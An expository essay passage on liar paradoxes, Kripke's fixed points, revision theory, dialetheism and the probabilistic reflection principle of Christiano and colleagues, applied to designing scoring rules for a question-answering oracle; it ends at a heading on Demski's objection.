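Campbell-Moore's *Self-Referential Probability* (2016) extends both the Kleene and the supervaluation constructions to probability, using ranges or sets of probabilities instead of single numbers.

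### An oracle that may answer "undefined"

The theory gives an objective for an oracle with three possible answers. Let (E, A) be the least fixed point for the question language under the Kleene tables. On the question whether P, "yes" scores 1 if P is in E, "no" scores 1 if P is in A, and "undefined" scores 1 if P is in neither. Every other answer scores 0.

The liar question is "Is the true answer to this question 'no'?" Let N be the statement it asks about. The true answer is "no" exactly when N is false, so N is equivalent to "N is false". N has no value at stage 0 and can gain one only if it had one at an earlier stage, so it never gets one. "Undefined" therefore scores 1, and "yes" and "no" score 0. In the truth-teller question, N is equivalent to "N is true", and the same reasoning gives the same scores.

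Speranski (2017), in *Notes on the computational aspects of Kripke's theory of truth*, writes undefined as one half and computes the value of "not P" as 1 minus the value of P. The truth value of N is then one half, which satisfies the liar question's equation from the first section, x = 1 − x. Each answer still scores 0 or 1, because the grader works in a metalanguage, where every sentence either has a value at the fixed point or does not. The question language has no word for being undefined, and questions that mention it need separate treatment. Kripke acknowledged the dependence on a metalanguage, writing that "the ghost of the Tarski hierarchy" was still present.

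"Undefined" should mean that a question has no truth value, not that the oracle doesn't know the answer. Whether a particular program halts is a question of arithmetic with a truth value at stage 0, so "undefined" scores 0 even if nobody can find the answer. Allowing "undefined" also does not help with questions about the oracle's own output. If the oracle replies "undefined" to "Will your answer to this question be 'no'?", then its answer was not "no" and the correct reply was "no". "Undefined" therefore scores 0, as do "yes" and "no".

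The designers have to choose a fixed point and a way of handling gaps before they can score anything, and the choice affects which answer is correct:

| Statement the question asks about | Least fixed point, strong Kleene | Largest intrinsic fixed point, strong Kleene | Least fixed point, supervaluation (VC) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence 1 (grounded) | yes | yes | yes |
| Sentence 2 (liar) | undefined | undefined | undefined |
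| Sentence 3 (truth-teller) | undefined | undefined | undefined |
| Sentences 4 and 5 (cycle) | undefined | yes | undefined |
| Sentence 2 or its negation | undefined | undefined | yes |
| Sentence d | undefined | yes | yes |

Kripke thought the least fixed point was probably the most natural model of the ordinary concept of truth, but he made no firm recommendation. Čulina, in *How to Conquer the Liar*, argues for the largest intrinsic one. For an oracle, a maximal fixed point seems the worst choice, because "yes" or "no" to the truth-teller would be correct only because the designers had chosen it. The largest intrinsic fixed point avoids this and settles more questions than the least one, but a grader can confirm that a value is intrinsic only by ruling out conflicts with every other fixed point. Under supervaluation, the oracle would have to answer "yes" to "Is the liar true or not true?"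 and "undefined" to each half on its own, which is awkward for anyone who asks a follow-up question.

Once the designers have chosen, the objective passes the same three tests as Tarski's hierarchy for questions about truth, without subscripts or a gatekeeper to work out each question's level.

### What a grader would have to compute

Computability is a much greater problem. Stage 0 already assigns a truth value to every sentence of arithmetic, and by Tarski's theorem not even a formula of arithmetic can pick out the true ones. Later stages add more truth values. As Speranski reports, John Burgess showed in 1986 that the set of sentences true at the least fixed point is Π¹₁-complete. A Π¹₁ problem can be written as "for every set X of whole numbers, …", where the rest is a formula of arithmetic about X. "Complete" means that the set is itself such a problem and that a computer program can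 translate any other such problem into it.

To see where the difficulty comes from, suppose a program lists the legal moves from each position of a game, possibly infinitely many, and someone wants to know whether every line of play must end. For each position p, let θₚ be the sentence "For every position q one move after p, θ_q is true". If p has no legal moves, θₚ is vacuously true at stage 0. If every line of play ends, the sentences become true in turn from the final positions back to the starting one, perhaps over infinitely many stages. If some line of play goes on forever, each sentence along it depends on the next, and none ever gets a value.

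So a grader that could score "Is the sentence for the starting position true?" could decide, for any such game, whether it must end, which is a standard Π¹₁-complete problem. Even a machine that could solve the halting problem, or decide every sentence of arithmetic, could not do this. Speranski's proof of the lower bound uses a similar construction, with sentences that need longer and longer sequences of stages. The whole process runs for more stages than any well-ordering that a computer program can describe.

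Supervaluation makes each step harder. Under the Kleene tables, every stage that a program can describe is simpler than the final result. Under supervaluation, the sentences true at the first evaluation already form a set at least as hard as any Π¹₁ problem, because checking every completion means checking every set of sentences. Choosing a different fixed point does not remove the problem. Kremer summarizes Burgess's survey of the sets that might represent truth in such languages, and none is simpler than Π¹₁ or its counterpart Σ¹₁, whose definitions begin with "there is a set" instead of "for every set".

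A grader might instead ask for a proof. *Minimising disquotational truth* (Brocci and Leigh, 2026) uses a related construction that keeps classical logic and applies the T-schema only to sentences in which the truth predicate stands under an even number of negations, which excludes the liar. Its proof system allows circular proofs, under conditions that make the circularity a valid form of induction. Everything the system proves is true at the construction's least fixed point. An oracle could support a "yes" with such a proof, and a computer could check it. However, no sound proof system with a mechanical checker can prove every sentence that is true at the least fixed point, because a program could then list all those sentences, and their set would be far simpler than Π¹₁. "Undefined" is harder to support, since it requires an argument that no stage, finite or infinite, gives the sentence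 a value.

### Finite systems

The difficulty disappears when a question concerns a finite list of sentences whose other parts the grader can check. Andrews and San Mauro (2025), in *On the Complexity of the Grounded Semantics for Infinite Argumentation Frameworks*, find the same contrast in the study of arguments that attack one another, where cautious reasoners also accept the least fixed point of an operation. A computer can find this fixed point quickly when the number of arguments is finite, but the problem becomes maximally complex when there are infinitely many.

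The grader starts by marking all n sentences in a system "undefined", then evaluates them in rounds with the Kleene tables. Every round except the last gives at least one more sentence a value, so the grader finishes after at most n + 1 rounds. Any sentence still undefined at the end would stay undefined in further rounds.

The grader could then check the remaining sentences by exhaustive search, as the solver in *Phantom Paradoxes* does for systems of four to six items. The solver tries every assignment of true and false and reports whether any are consistent and, if so, whether a given sentence is true in all of them, false in all of them, or true in some and false in others. This distinguishes the liar from the truth-teller and finds the solution to cycles like sentences 4 and 5. Twenty remaining sentences have about a million possible assignments, and 60 have about a billion billion.

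Exhaustive search has another drawback as an objective. If the list contains even one liar sentence, a search over the whole list finds no consistent assignment, so unrelated questions get no answer either. The grader can avoid this by running Kripke's process first and then searching each group of connected sentences separately.

The other drawback is that a person who can add sentences to the list can decide the value of a truth-teller. Let r be "r is true", and suppose someone adds s, "s is not true, or r is true". If r is false, s becomes a liar, so the only consistent assignment makes both r and s true. Changing the second half of s to "r is not true" forces r to be false. In Kripke's theory neither addition affects r, which stays undefined even in the largest intrinsic fixed point, because s can be undefined when r is false.

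Supervaluation also has a finite form. *On the Equivalence Between Abstract Dialectical Frameworks and Logic Programs* (2019) describes an operation that gives each statement the value on which all two-valued completions agree. Two wordings of a condition get the same value if they are equivalent in ordinary logic. The Kleene tables can give such wordings different values, so under them an oracle could lose a point for answering "yes" to one wording and earn a point for answering "yes" to the other. However, the obvious way to check all the completions takes exponential time.

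The auditor's log is a finite system of this kind. In the week with nine right answers out of twelve, the oracle scores 1 for "no". In the week with an even split, "yes" and "no" both score 0, because "yes" makes the statement a liar sentence and "no" makes it a truth-teller. If the oracle replies "undefined", the outcome depends on whether "undefined" counts as a wrong answer, which the question language cannot express.

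## Questions that mention the answer "undefined"

Kripke's question language has no word for "undefined", but English does, and anyone who learns that an oracle may answer "undefined" can use the word in a question. Someone might ask, "Is the true answer to this question either 'no' or 'undefined'?" There are three answers to try:

- If the true answer is "yes", then the true answer is "no" or "undefined", so it is not "yes".
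- If the true answer is "no", it is one of the two that the question names, so the true answer is "yes".
- If the true answer is "undefined", it is again one of the two, so the true answer is "yes".

Philosophers call this the revenge problem, because the notion that was supposed to solve the liar paradox makes a new one possible. Changing the label doesn't help, since the recipe in Beall's *Prolegomenon to future revenge* (2007) works for any category X. If liar sentences are put in X, the sentence "This sentence is either not true or in X" can consistently only be both true and in X. For an oracle, this would make "undefined" and "yes" both right answers to one question, although "undefined" was meant for questions with no true answer.

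The auditor from the earlier sections can run into the problem without using the word "undefined". Suppose six of the week's twelve answers scored 1 and six scored 0, and the auditor asks, "Did most of this week's answers score 0?" The reply counts as the week's thirteenth answer. If "yes" scores 0, seven of the thirteen answers scored 0, so "yes" is right and should score 1. If "yes" scores 1, only six scored 0, so "yes" is wrong and should score 0. In the last section, the Kripkean grader gave "yes" a 0 in the even week. Because the question is now about scores, that 0 makes "yes" right.

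### Why Kripke's language has no such word

Suppose we add to Kripke's language a predicate N that means "false or undefined", so that N is true of every sentence outside the extension E and false of every sentence in it. The diagonal lemma gives a sentence ρ equivalent to N(⌜ρ⌝). If ρ is in E, N is false of it, so ρ is false and does not belong in E. If ρ is outside E, N is true of it, so ρ is true and belongs in E. The enlarged language therefore has no fixed point.

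Kripke's stages reach a fixed point because filling a gap never changes a truth value assigned at an earlier stage. N violates this condition because at stage 0, E is empty, so N is true of every sentence, but N must become false of each sentence that later turns out to be true.

The original language contains the sentence "The liar is not true", but that sentence is equivalent to the liar, so it is undefined too. "The liar is neither true nor false" is also undefined, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows that, in this setting, it is equivalent to "The liar is both true and false". So a person who accepts Kripke's theory cannot use his language to state its verdict on the liar. Kripke conceded this limitation, calling it the "ghost" of Tarski's hierarchy. MIRI's researchers complain that undefinedness cannot be tested from inside the language.

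### A stronger language for the grader

An oracle's designers can accept this limit and define "undefined" only in the grader's language. They need a separate grader anyway, so the limit is a smaller problem for them than for a theory of English. The answer to the liar question is still "undefined", and the oracle refuses the revenge question because it is not in the question language.

The designers could also add a second level of questions that use the words "true₁" and "undefined₁" to describe answers to questions in the original language. The oracle can then explain its earlier verdicts, because the correct answer to "Is the liar question undefined₁?" is "yes". The revenge question becomes "Is the true₁ answer to this question either 'no' or 'undefined₁'?" This is a second-level question, so it has no true₁ answer, and the correct reply is "no".

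Beall warns that some revenge objections are too easy. A formal language such as Kripke's is a simplified model of English, and "not true in the model" is a notion from the set theory used to build it. The formal language's inability to express that notion matters only if English has a matching notion that the model should have captured. This defence is weaker for an oracle, because "scores 1" is the rule by which the designers train or select the system, and any user who knows how that works can ask about it. The designers also face the problems of Tarski's hierarchy again: they need a gatekeeper for English questions, and nobody can ask about all levels at once.

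### Revision theory: the verdict that keeps changing

Anil Gupta and Hans Herzberger independently proposed the revision theory of truth in 1982, and Gupta and Nuel Belnap gave it its standard form in a 1993 book. The theory keeps ordinary two-valued logic but gives up the idea that "true" picks out a fixed set of sentences. It treats the T-schema as a rule for revising guesses about which sentences are true. One starts with any guess, evaluates every sentence under it, and uses the results as the next guess.

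| | Guess | 1st revision | 2nd | 3rd | 4th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liar question | yes | no | yes | no | yes |
| Truth-teller question | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Truth-teller question | no | no | no | no | no |
| Is sentence 4 true? | no | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Is sentence 5 true? | no | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Revenge question | undefined | yes | no | yes | no |

Sentences 4 and 5 are the cycle from the last section ("Sentence 5 is true" and "Sentence 4 is not true, or sentence 5 is true"). They settle on true within three revisions from any starting guess, so they are categorically true in the revision theory, though they were undefined in Kripke's least fixed point. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Revision Theory of Truth* (1995) has a similar example with three sentences. The truth-teller keeps whatever value one guesses. The liar and the revenge question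 never settle. Even if one guesses "undefined", the first revision replaces it, because two-valued evaluation returns only "yes" or "no".

The best argument for revision theory is that it can describe how a stronger liar behaves. Gupta and Belnap complain that gap theories handle only a "weak liar", whose "not" leaves an undefined sentence undefined. With a stronger "not", which makes the negation of an undefined sentence true, there is no fixed point, but revision theory doesn't need one.

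However, an oscillating verdict does not determine a score. On the liar and revenge questions, averaging the scores over the finite stages would give both "yes" and "no" one half, the solution of x = 1 − x from the first section. But the truth-teller's average would depend on the starting guess, which is arbitrary.

The designers could instead add a third answer, "unstable", defined in terms of categorical truth. But let σ be the sentence "σ is not categorically true". If σ is not categorically true, it is true at every revision from any starting guess, so it is categorically true. If σ is categorically true, it is false at every revision, so it is not categorically true. To avoid this contradiction, "categorically true" also has to stay in a metalanguage. The computation also gets harder. Gupta and Belnap's general theory covers circular definitions of any concept, and Philip Kremer proved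 in 1993 that for some definitions the set of valid sentences is at least as complex as Π¹₂, the class above Π¹₁ whose problems have the form "for every set there is a set such that...".

### Dialetheism: "yes" and "no" are both correct

The philosopher Graham Priest accepts the contradiction and holds that the liar is both true and false, a view called dialetheism. In ordinary logic every sentence follows from a contradiction, so Priest uses a logic, LP, in which that isn't so. LP keeps the principle that at least one of a sentence and its negation is true, so no sentence is undefined.

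For the dialetheist, "yes" and "no" are both correct answers to the liar question, and each scores 1. The same is true of the revenge question, which asks whether the true answer is "no" or "undefined". Since "undefined" is never a correct answer, this amounts to asking whether the true answer is "no", which is the liar question. Unlike the gap theorist, the dialetheist can state this verdict in the language itself. Priest also argues from the idea that truth is the aim of assertion, which is literally the case for an oracle with a truth objective.

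The drawback appears when a reader wants to rely on an answer. If the oracle answers "no" to "Will the reactor overheat?", the reader needs to know that "yes" is wrong, but in this theory "no" can be correct without "yes" being wrong. The oracle would have to add that "no" is the only correct answer. Some critics think dialetheists cannot explain what it is for a sentence to be true and not also false. We can express their worry as the question "Is 'no' the only correct answer to this question?"

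- If only "yes" is correct, then "no" is the only correct answer, which is a contradiction.
- If only "no" is correct, then the question describes the situation correctly, so "yes" is correct too.
- If both are correct, then "no" is not the only correct answer, so "yes" is wrong.

A dialetheist can reply that "yes" is both correct and not correct here too. But the objective has to return one number for each answer, so the grader has to be consistent even if some contradictions are true.

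Conditional questions cause a separate problem, a version of Curry's paradox. Suppose someone asks, "Is it the case that if 'yes' is a correct answer to this question, the reactor is safe?" Assume that "yes" is correct. Then the conditional holds, and so does its "if" part, so the reactor is safe. This shows that if "yes" is correct, the reactor is safe. That is what the question asks, so "yes" is correct, and the reactor is safe. The argument uses no facts about the reactor. Calling "no" correct as well does not help, because the argument needs only that "yes" is correct. The dialetheist has to treat this case separately from the liar, for example by changing the rules for "if".

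A related family of theories keeps every inference of ordinary logic but does not always let people chain them together. Nicolai and Stern (2021), in *Modes of Truth*, explain that on this approach the liar sentence and its negation are both valid. This would be awkward in an oracle, whose users may want to combine several answers in an argument.

### Field's determinacy operator, and contextualism

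In *Saving Truth from Paradox* (2008), the philosopher Hartry Field keeps Kripke's single truth predicate and adds a new "if". Under the Kleene tables, "if A then B" means only "not A or B", which left the T-schema undefined for the liar. Under Field's conditional, every instance of the T-schema is true, and B still follows from A and "if A then B". To block the reactor argument, Field has to give up the step from "B follows from A" to "if A then B". He shows that the theory is consistent by building models using Kripke's fixed points for "true" and revision sequences for the new conditional.

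Field uses the conditional to define an operator, "determinately", which makes it possible to say in the language that the liar is not determinately true. If "undefined" means that neither answer is determinately correct, the oracle can give that answer to the liar question and explain it. The revenge problem arises with the sentence "This sentence is not determinately true." Describing its status requires a stronger operator, "determinately determinately", which has a liar sentence of its own. Field accepts infinitely many such operators. Each revenge question can be answered using a stronger operator, but no single operator is enough for all of them. An oracle would need an endless supply of answers, "undefined₁", "undefined₂" and so on, which is a hierarchy again, although there is now only one word for truth.

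Critics also object that in the set theory describing the models, every sentence either has the top value or does not, and one can build a liar from "does not have the top value". Field replies that a value in a model is a technical device, not truth. Rossi (2018), in *Model-theoretic semantics and revenge paradoxes*, argues against this strategy and holds that such arguments can reveal real limits on what a language expresses. Field's reply also creates a problem for an oracle. If the designers use the values as scores, users can ask about them; otherwise, the designers still have to say what the score is. Murzi and Rossi (2019), in *Generalized Revenge*, give a general template for revenge against the main non-classical theories. They argue that each theory fails to characterize either the paradoxical sentences or the unparadoxical ones.

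Contextualists take revenge to be the core of the paradox. Suppose the liar sentence is "This sentence does not express a true proposition." One concludes that it expresses no proposition, and therefore no true one, which seems to make the sentence true after all. Following work by Charles Parsons and Tyler Burge in the 1970s, contextualists hold that both conclusions are correct and that the context changes between them. On this view, the liar question and the revenge question would have no true answer when asked, but someone reflecting on that afterwards could truly answer "yes". A grader would have to decide which context to use, and contextualists disagree about what triggers the change. To stay consistent, contextualists must also limit the range of phrases such as "in any context", so an auditor could not ask whether an answer is correct in every context.

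### Saying nothing

An oracle that answers "undefined" makes a claim, which can be wrong. It could instead decline to answer, which asserts nothing. Declining to say that the liar is true is not the same as saying that it is not true. Beall describes a "quietist" who refuses to classify liar sentences at all. This avoids revenge paradoxes but gives no account of truth, which is a serious defect in a theory. An oracle can be useful without such an account.

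An oracle that refuses to answer a question has to do so without giving a reason. If it replies "Your question is meaningless," it has made a claim, and someone can build a revenge question from that claim. The same problem arises in *The liar "revenge"?*, a 2015 mailing-list post. One participant proposes that it is worth asking whether a string of words is true only if the string is a meaningful sentence. Another replies with a sentence that says, in effect, that it is either untrue or not worth asking that question about.

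Suppose "yes" and "no" score 1 when right and 0 when wrong, and silence always scores s, a fixed number between 0 and 1. A grader can score silence without knowing the truth. This is a big advantage over "undefined", because confirming that a sentence never gets a value can be harder than the halting problem. Silence is also the best reply to "Will your answer to this question be 'no'?", since "yes" and "no" both score 0.

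But silence does not remove revenge from the objective as a whole, because "yes" and "no" still need scores even if the oracle never gives those answers. Take the question "Does 'yes' score 0 on this question?" The answer "yes" is wrong if it scores 1 and right if it scores 0. The designers can stipulate that both answers score 0 on such questions. The objective is then well defined and silence is best, but "yes" is a true answer that scores 0. The same thing happened with the sentence γ and the grading program G in the section on Tarski's theorem.

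The number of useful answers lost depends on s. If the oracle gives "yes" a probability of p on an ordinary question, its expected score for answering is the larger of p and 1 − p, which is at least one half. So if s is 0.4, the oracle still answers every ordinary question, but stays silent when it can determine that "yes" and "no" would both score 0. If s is 0.9, it is silent whenever it is less than 90% sure of the answer.

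The oracle may also be unsure whether a question is paradoxical. If s is 0.4 and the oracle's guess would have even odds of being right on a non-paradoxical question, it prefers silence once it thinks there is more than a 20% chance that both answers score 0. It then withholds some answers that would have been right, and the reader can't tell whether the question was paradoxical or just hard.

If the oracle stays silent in the auditor's evenly split week, the log still holds twelve answers, six right and six wrong. The wrong answers are not a majority, so the answer to the auditor's question is "no", which would have been useful to the auditor. But the oracle cannot give this answer without adding a thirteenth to the log.

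## Probability in place of truth: the reflection principle

An auditor would learn more from a probability than from silence or "undefined". In *Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic* (2013), Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász proved that a language can contain an expression for the probabilities of its own sentences, including sentences that mention those probabilities. What the language states about these probabilities is accurate only to within an error smaller than any positive fraction.

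### What the authors wanted

The result came out of a MIRI workshop. Yudkowsky's post *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic* describes how Christiano arrived with the idea and the group spent a week proving that successive versions of it could not work. They found a version that worked a day after the workshop was due to end.

The motivation for the reflection principle was AI systems that write their own successors. Such a system should be able to trust its successor's reasoning, but a mathematical theory can generally prove the soundness only of weaker theories. If every system needs a proof of its successor's soundness, each successor has to be weaker than the last, much as each language in Tarski's hierarchy can define truth only for the languages below it. The goal was a system that could at least express that everything it believes is probably true.

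Besides the missing word for "undefined", they object in the excerpt that MIRI published that Kripke's approach doesn't limit how many sentences stay undefined. For a system that reasons about itself, these include sentences about many properties of interest as well as the pathological cases. They add that we have to treat most meaningful claims probabilistically anyway, so letting some sentences have values between 0 and 1 loses little.

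### Probabilities for sentences

Let L be a language that can express arithmetic and has a name for every rational number, and let T be a consistent theory in L, such as the usual axioms of arithmetic. Adding a symbol P to L gives a language L′ with sentences like P(⌜φ⌝) < 0.3. Let ℙ be a function, defined outside the language, that assigns a number to each sentence of L′. The problem is how accurately P can describe ℙ.

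The authors require ℙ to be coherent. A model of L′ is an interpretation of its symbols that makes every sentence true or false. ℙ is coherent if one can spread a total weight of 1 over models so that ℙ(φ) is always the weight of the models in which φ is true. This amounts to three conditions:

- Every sentence gets a number between 0 and 1, and logically equivalent sentences get the same number.
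- Every tautology gets 1.
- ℙ(φ) = ℙ(φ and ψ) + ℙ(φ and not ψ).

Soares's *Walkthrough of “Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic”* explains why conditions of this kind are enough. The construction goes through a list of all the sentences. Whenever the sentences accepted so far do not settle the next one, it accepts that sentence with the probability ℙ gives it conditional on them, and accepts its negation with the remaining probability. This produces a random complete theory, and the chance that it contains φ is ℙ(φ). Every consistent theory has a model, so the random theories supply the weights. Readers of the walkthrough noticed that the paper's draft did not require equivalent sentences to get the same probability, and they could not derive this from its axioms. With that requirement added, contradictions get probability 0, because a contradiction q is equivalent both to "q and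 q" and to "q and not q", so ℙ(q) = 2ℙ(q).

ℙ must also assign probability 1 to every theorem of T. The logic remains two-valued, so "G or not G" has probability 1 for every sentence G, even a paradoxical one.

### Why exact self-knowledge is contradictory

The natural counterpart of the T-schema would be

a < ℙ(φ) < b if and only if ℙ(a < P(⌜φ⌝) < b) = 1,

for every sentence φ of L′ and all rational numbers a and b. No coherent ℙ satisfies this. By the diagonal lemma there is a sentence K equivalent to P(⌜K⌝) < 1.

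1. Suppose ℙ(K) < 1. Reading the principle from left to right, ℙ gives 1 to "P(⌜K⌝) < 1". That sentence is equivalent to K, so ℙ(K) = 1, which contradicts the supposition.
2. So ℙ(K) = 1, and ℙ gives 1 to the equivalent sentence "P(⌜K⌝) < 1". Reading the principle from right to left, ℙ(K) < 1, which is again a contradiction.

A one-way principle also fails if it demands exact values. Campbell-Moore discusses the rule that if ℙ(φ) = x, then ℙ(P(⌜φ⌝) = x) = 1. Under this rule, ℙ always gives probability 1 to the correct claim about which side of 30% its own value for the 30% sentence lies on. That claim settles whether the sentence holds, so ℙ must give the sentence 0 or 1, and both are wrong.

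Even an axiom that concerns only probability 1 can lead to a contradiction. *Axioms for typefree subjective probability* (2022) considers adding an axiom that if φ has probability 1, then the claim that φ has probability 1 also has probability 1. Let λ be equivalent to "λ does not have probability 1", and suppose λ has probability 1. By the axiom, the claim that λ has probability 1 also has probability 1. That claim is equivalent to "not λ", so λ and "not λ" both have probability 1, which is impossible. Hence λ does not have probability 1. This is equivalent to λ, so we have proved λ. Anything provable has probability 1, so λ has probability 1 after all, which is a contradiction.

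### The reflection principle

Christiano and his colleagues keep only the left-to-right half of the exact principle. For every sentence φ of L′ and all rational numbers a and b,

if a < ℙ(φ) < b, then ℙ(a < P(⌜φ⌝) < b) = 1.

If ℙ(φ) is 0.62, for example, ℙ gives probability 1 to "P(⌜φ⌝) is between 0.61 and 0.63" and to the same statement for every smaller interval around 0.62. The principle does not require certainty that P(⌜φ⌝) is exactly 0.62, because every open interval around 0.62 also contains other numbers.

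The principle has a useful contrapositive:

if ℙ(a ≤ P(⌜φ⌝) ≤ b) > 0, then a ≤ ℙ(φ) ≤ b.

If ℙ assigns nonzero probability to "a ≤ P(⌜φ⌝) ≤ b", then ℙ(φ) does lie between a and b, endpoints included. Suppose instead that ℙ(φ) is greater than b. Then it lies strictly between b and 2, so by the reflection principle ℙ assigns probability 1 to "P(⌜φ⌝) > b" and 0 to "a ≤ P(⌜φ⌝) ≤ b". The argument is similar if ℙ(φ) is less than a.

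### The 30% sentence

Let G be the sentence "You give this statement a probability below 30%", where "you" refers to ℙ. Formally, G is equivalent to P(⌜G⌝) < 0.3.

- Suppose ℙ(G) is below 0.3. By reflection, ℙ gives 1 to "P(⌜G⌝) < 0.3". That is equivalent to G, so ℙ(G) = 1, a contradiction.
- Suppose ℙ(G) is above 0.3. By reflection, ℙ gives 1 to "P(⌜G⌝) > 0.3", which implies that G is false. So ℙ(G) = 0, a contradiction.

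The only value left is 0.3. If ℙ(G) is exactly 0.3, reflection applies only to intervals with 0.3 strictly inside. No such interval settles whether P(⌜G⌝) is below 0.3, so neither argument applies. The sentence "P(⌜G⌝) < 0.3" is equivalent to G, so its probability is also 0.3.

| Statement | Probability that ℙ gives it | Does it hold of ℙ(G) = 0.3? |
|---|---|---|
| P(⌜G⌝) is above 0.2999 | 1 | yes |
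| P(⌜G⌝) is below 0.30001 | 1 | yes |
| P(⌜G⌝) is below 0.3 | 0.3 | no |
| P(⌜G⌝) is 0.3 or above | 0.7 | yes |

In Yudkowsky's gloss, the system replies that the value has about a 30% chance of being a tiny bit under 0.3 and a 70% chance of being a tiny bit over. The 70% also includes the possibility that the value is exactly 0.3, and the argument does not split it between those two cases.

"A tiny bit" here means an infinitesimal amount, one smaller than every positive fraction. ℙ assigns probability 1 to P(⌜G⌝) being within 0.001 of 0.3, within 0.000001 of it, and so on, yet it assigns probability 30% to P(⌜G⌝) being below 0.3. No ordinary number is infinitesimally below 0.3, but the axioms of arithmetic also have "nonstandard" models with extra numbers, some of which can be infinitesimal.

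*Reflective probability distributions and standard models of arithmetic* uses a sentence like K to show that nonstandard models are unavoidable. Under the one-way principle, only step 1 of the argument about K survives, so ℙ(K) = 1. ℙ then assigns probability 1 to the claim that P(⌜K⌝) is below 1, and also to the claims that it is above 0.9, above 0.99, and so on. Countably many claims that each have probability 1 also have probability 1 jointly. So with probability 1, P(⌜K⌝) is less than 1 but greater than every ordinary fraction below 1. ℙ therefore assigns probability 0 to the standard models, which contain only the ordinary numbers.

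### Why such an assignment exists

The 30% sentence has only one possible value, but that does not show that some ℙ satisfies the principle for every sentence at once. The proof that such a ℙ exists uses Kakutani's fixed-point theorem, and the 30% sentence illustrates the idea.

Suppose ℙ gives G probability x, and a second assignment is certain, to any precision short of exactness, that P(⌜G⌝) is x. If x is below 0.3, the second assignment must give G probability 1. If x is above 0.3, it must give G probability 0. If x is exactly 0.3, it can give G any probability from 0 to 1, because P(⌜G⌝) could lie infinitesimally to either side of 0.3. The graph of these possible values against x is a horizontal line at height 1, a vertical drop at x = 0.3, and a horizontal line at height 0. The diagonal, where both assignments give G the same probability, crosses the vertical part at 0.3. Without the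 vertical part, the graph would jump over the diagonal and there would be no fixed point.

The full proof does this for all the sentences of L′ together.

Let A be the set of coherent assignments that give 1 to every theorem of T. Each assignment is a point in a space with one coordinate between 0 and 1 for every sentence. A is not empty, because T has a model, and we can interpret P in that model in any way and put all the weight on the result. A is convex, meaning that a weighted average of two members is also a member, because averaging two distributions of weight over models gives another one. The whole space is compact by Tychonoff's theorem, and A is closed, so A is compact too. Every sequence in A therefore has a subsequence that converges to a point in A.

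The map f sends each ℙ in A to the set of all assignments in A that give probability 1 to every statement "a < P(⌜φ⌝) < b" for which a < ℙ(φ) < b. ℙ satisfies the reflection principle exactly when it is a member of f(ℙ).

**The sets f(ℙ) are nonempty.** In any model of T, we can interpret P so that P(⌜φ⌝) equals ℙ(φ) for every φ. Every statement on the list is then true in the model, so the assignment that gives 1 to sentences true in the model and 0 to the rest belongs to f(ℙ). This assignment usually differs from ℙ. For instance, if ℙ gives the 30% sentence 0.1, the sentence is true in the model, so the new assignment gives it 1. This construction works for every ℙ because the axioms of T do not mention P and so cannot conflict with the values we choose for it.

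**They are convex.** If two assignments both give a statement probability 1, so does any average of them.

**The graph of f is closed.** Suppose a sequence ℙ₁, ℙ₂, … converges to ℙ sentence by sentence, and assignments ℙ′ₙ in f(ℙₙ) converge to ℙ′. To show that ℙ′ belongs to f(ℙ), suppose a < ℙ(φ) < b. Then a < ℙₙ(φ) < b for all large enough n, so ℙ′ₙ assigns probability 1 to "a < P(⌜φ⌝) < b" for those n, and the limit ℙ′ does too.

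The last step needs strict inequalities, because if ℙₙ(φ) approaches 0.3 from below, the limit lies in the interval "0.3 or above" although no member of the sequence does. One of the paper's authors reported in the discussion of Yudkowsky's post that they had tried closed intervals without success. A version for all closed intervals cannot work, because the interval from x to x would again require exact self-knowledge.

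Kakutani's theorem applies to a map that has a closed graph and takes each point of a nonempty, compact, convex space to a nonempty, convex subset of that space. It guarantees a point that belongs to the set it is mapped to, which here is a reflective ℙ. Readers pointed out that the original theorem covers only finitely many dimensions, so the proof needs a later extension to infinite-dimensional spaces. The theorem does not show how to find ℙ, and ℙ can satisfy the reflection principle without assigning probability 1 to the principle as a general statement.

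### Truth-tellers and a conditional about the reactor

Let H be "You give this statement a probability above 30%". If ℙ(H) is above 0.3, ℙ is certain that P(⌜H⌝) is above 0.3, so ℙ(H) must be 1. If ℙ(H) is below 0.3, it must be 0. If it is exactly 0.3, reflection does not force it to take another value. The graph for H therefore crosses the diagonal at 0, 0.3 and 1, whereas the graph for G crosses it once.

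*Meditations on Löb's theorem and probabilistic logic*, a 2014 blog post, derives these three candidates and suggests that some truth-tellers might be true, some false and some in the middle. Running the existence proof on a smaller space shows that all three values are possible for H. If the proof uses only assignments that give H probability 0, then P(⌜H⌝) is 0 in the model that shows f(ℙ) is nonempty, so H is false there and the new assignment also gives it 0. The rest of the proof then produces a reflective ℙ with ℙ(H) = 0. The same argument works for 1. For 0.3, the new assignment gives weight 0.7 to a model where P(⌜H⌝) is exactly 0.3 and weight 0.3 to one where it is infinitesimally higher.

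Campbell-Moore gives everyday versions of both cases, adapted from other philosophers. Alice's insecure boss will promote her only if her confidence that she will get the promotion is below one half. If ℙ represents Alice's beliefs and she knows about the boss, her confidence has to be one half. A yoga student can do a handstand if and only if her confidence that she can is at least one half. Confidence levels of 0, one half and 1 are all stable for her.

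The blog post's author had hoped that a probabilistic version of Löb's theorem would settle the truth-tellers. Löb's theorem implies that a sentence equivalent to its own provability in arithmetic is provable. The probabilistic argument fails because one step needs an exact comparison, and the reflection principle supplies only approximate ones.

This failure has a benefit, because the theorem is related to Curry's paradox, which threatened to prove the reactor safe in the last section. Let C be "If you give this statement any probability above 0, you are certain that the reactor is safe", and suppose that ℙ gives 0.9 to the reactor's being safe. If ℙ(C) were above 0, ℙ would give probability 1 both to that fact and to its probability for safety being below 1. It would then have to give C probability 0, which is a contradiction. Hence ℙ(C) = 0, and the estimate for the reactor stays at 0.9.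 However, the condition in C is then false, so C is true when read as a claim about ℙ, and ℙ gives probability 0 to a true statement. Recognizing this would require ℙ to know that its value for C is exactly 0.

### Demski's "glut" objection

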